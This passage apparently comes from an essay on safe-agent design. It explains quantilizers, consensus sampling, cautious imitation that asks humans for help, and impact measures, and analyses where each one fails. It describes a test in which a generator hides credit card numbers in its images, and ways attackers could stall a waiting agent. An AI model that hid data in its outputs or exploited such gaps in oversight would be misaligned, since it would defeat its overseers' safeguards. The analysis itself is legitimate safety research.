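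As the error grows, the agent first selects less strictly and then stops acting. When no score is negative, as here, some cut-off has a positive guarantee only if copying the officials does too. The rule therefore lets an agent act only if copying the officials would be worthwhile even in the worst case. This is sensible if the designers know k, but for a role with no record they would have to guess it.

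Declining to act also improves the shared distribution of several sources. Dividing by Z made the probabilities add up to 1, but it weakened the guarantee by the same factor. If the agent instead does nothing with probability 1 − Z, its expected hidden cost is again at most 1/q times that of the best source. In the example with regulators and officers, it would seize the shipment half the time and otherwise do nothing.

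Kalai and colleagues' method, consensus sampling, lets designers adjust this trade-off.

1. Pick a source at random and draw an output from it.
2. Look up the probability that every source gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of them all. Here s is the number of sources the designers believe are safe.
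4. If the output is rejected, try again. After R failed attempts, give no answer.

With up to R attempts, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest sources. Allowing more attempts reduces refusals but weakens the guarantee. With two sources, s = 1 and Z = 0.5, one attempt fails half the time, while four attempts all fail about 6% of the time.

In an experiment with 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a credit card number in each of its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, whereas an equal mixture of the three sources would return one a third of the time. It declined to return any picture 37% of the time with one attempt and never with four. Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check, because the third source was easy to expose. It gave its own picture a probability of 1, and the others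 would almost never have produced the same one.

A chatbot that gives no answer does little harm, but an official who does nothing may let an attack go ahead. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also requires liveness, a distributed computing term meaning that a system eventually responds. Its method tracks how likely outputs are to be accepted after failed attempts and uses this to exclude models that are unsafe for the task. If the sources are human, excluding whoever blocks agreement could remove the only actor with scruples.

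### Asking for help in a crisis

Instead of giving up, an agent could ask a person what to do, as the cautious imitator in the travel-agency example does. The imitator weights its models of the person by how plausible they are given the person's record, then ranks them by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is small enough, the true model very probably stays in the set forever. While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, because it uses the smallest probability that any model in the set gives that action. This avoids the problem with unprecedented events described in the section on language models.

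The agent should also ask less over time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that if you cube the probability of asking at each step, the sum of the cubes over infinitely many steps is finite. The agent could still ask often under this guarantee. If the probability after t decisions were 1/t^0.4, the sum would be finite, but the agent would ask about 6,600 times in its first million decisions. They think a group of models might serve as a practical approximation of the set, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

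The agent would ask for help most often when something unprecedented happens, which is also when people have the least time. If 1,000 laboratories triggered an unfamiliar alarm at once and 20 officials needed ten minutes for each case, they would take more than eight hours to answer. The warning before the kind of catastrophe Bostrom describes could be that short. When Dallaire asked for help before the Rwandan genocide, his superiors in New York answered in time but told him not to act.

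Designers have to decide what the agent should do if nobody answers. If it waits, attackers can stop it from acting by creating a situation it has never seen. If it acts anyway, the protection disappears in the emergencies where it is most needed. It could take a temporary step while it waits, such as holding a shipment at customs for 12 hours, provided that the reference actors have often done the same without much harm. The designers would also have to recruit the people on call and settle their authority in advance, since there would be no time to do so during an attack.

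### Weighting actions by their impact

A commenter in an online discussion of quantilizers suggested basing an action's probability on its impact instead of on how likely a human would be to take it. Actions that changed the world less would get more probability, and the designers wouldn't need a complicated model of people. One proposed measure of impact is how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. By this measure, seizing power would be high impact even if nobody got hurt.

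An agent has many more ways to do nothing useful than to stop a catastrophe. Suppose there are a million pointless actions with no impact and ten useful ones with an impact of 10 each, and each unit of impact halves an action's weight. The useful actions together get about one part in 100 million of the total weight. To choose them reliably, the quantilizer would need a cut-off so strict that the cost bound would be 100 million times the average hidden cost. Nobody would know that average, because no actor has ever behaved according to these weights.

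An impact measure can also be wrong. Secretly releasing one vial of a virus might count as a small action until people fell ill. A comment on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a 2023 post by Jeremy Gillen, argues that impact measures treat only one particularly bad symptom of optimising an imperfect score, whereas limiting the optimisation addresses the cause.

Designers could use a measure of impact to adjust a human record instead of replacing it. In the first pathogen example, officials raid the site 2% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so 20% of the time. If the designers cut the raid's weight to a tenth and rescaled the distribution, the quantilizer would choose it about 2% of the time, even though it still scored highest. This works for harms that the measure captures, but it would also reduce the probability of closing every DNA company for a month,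 even if that were the only way to stop an attack.
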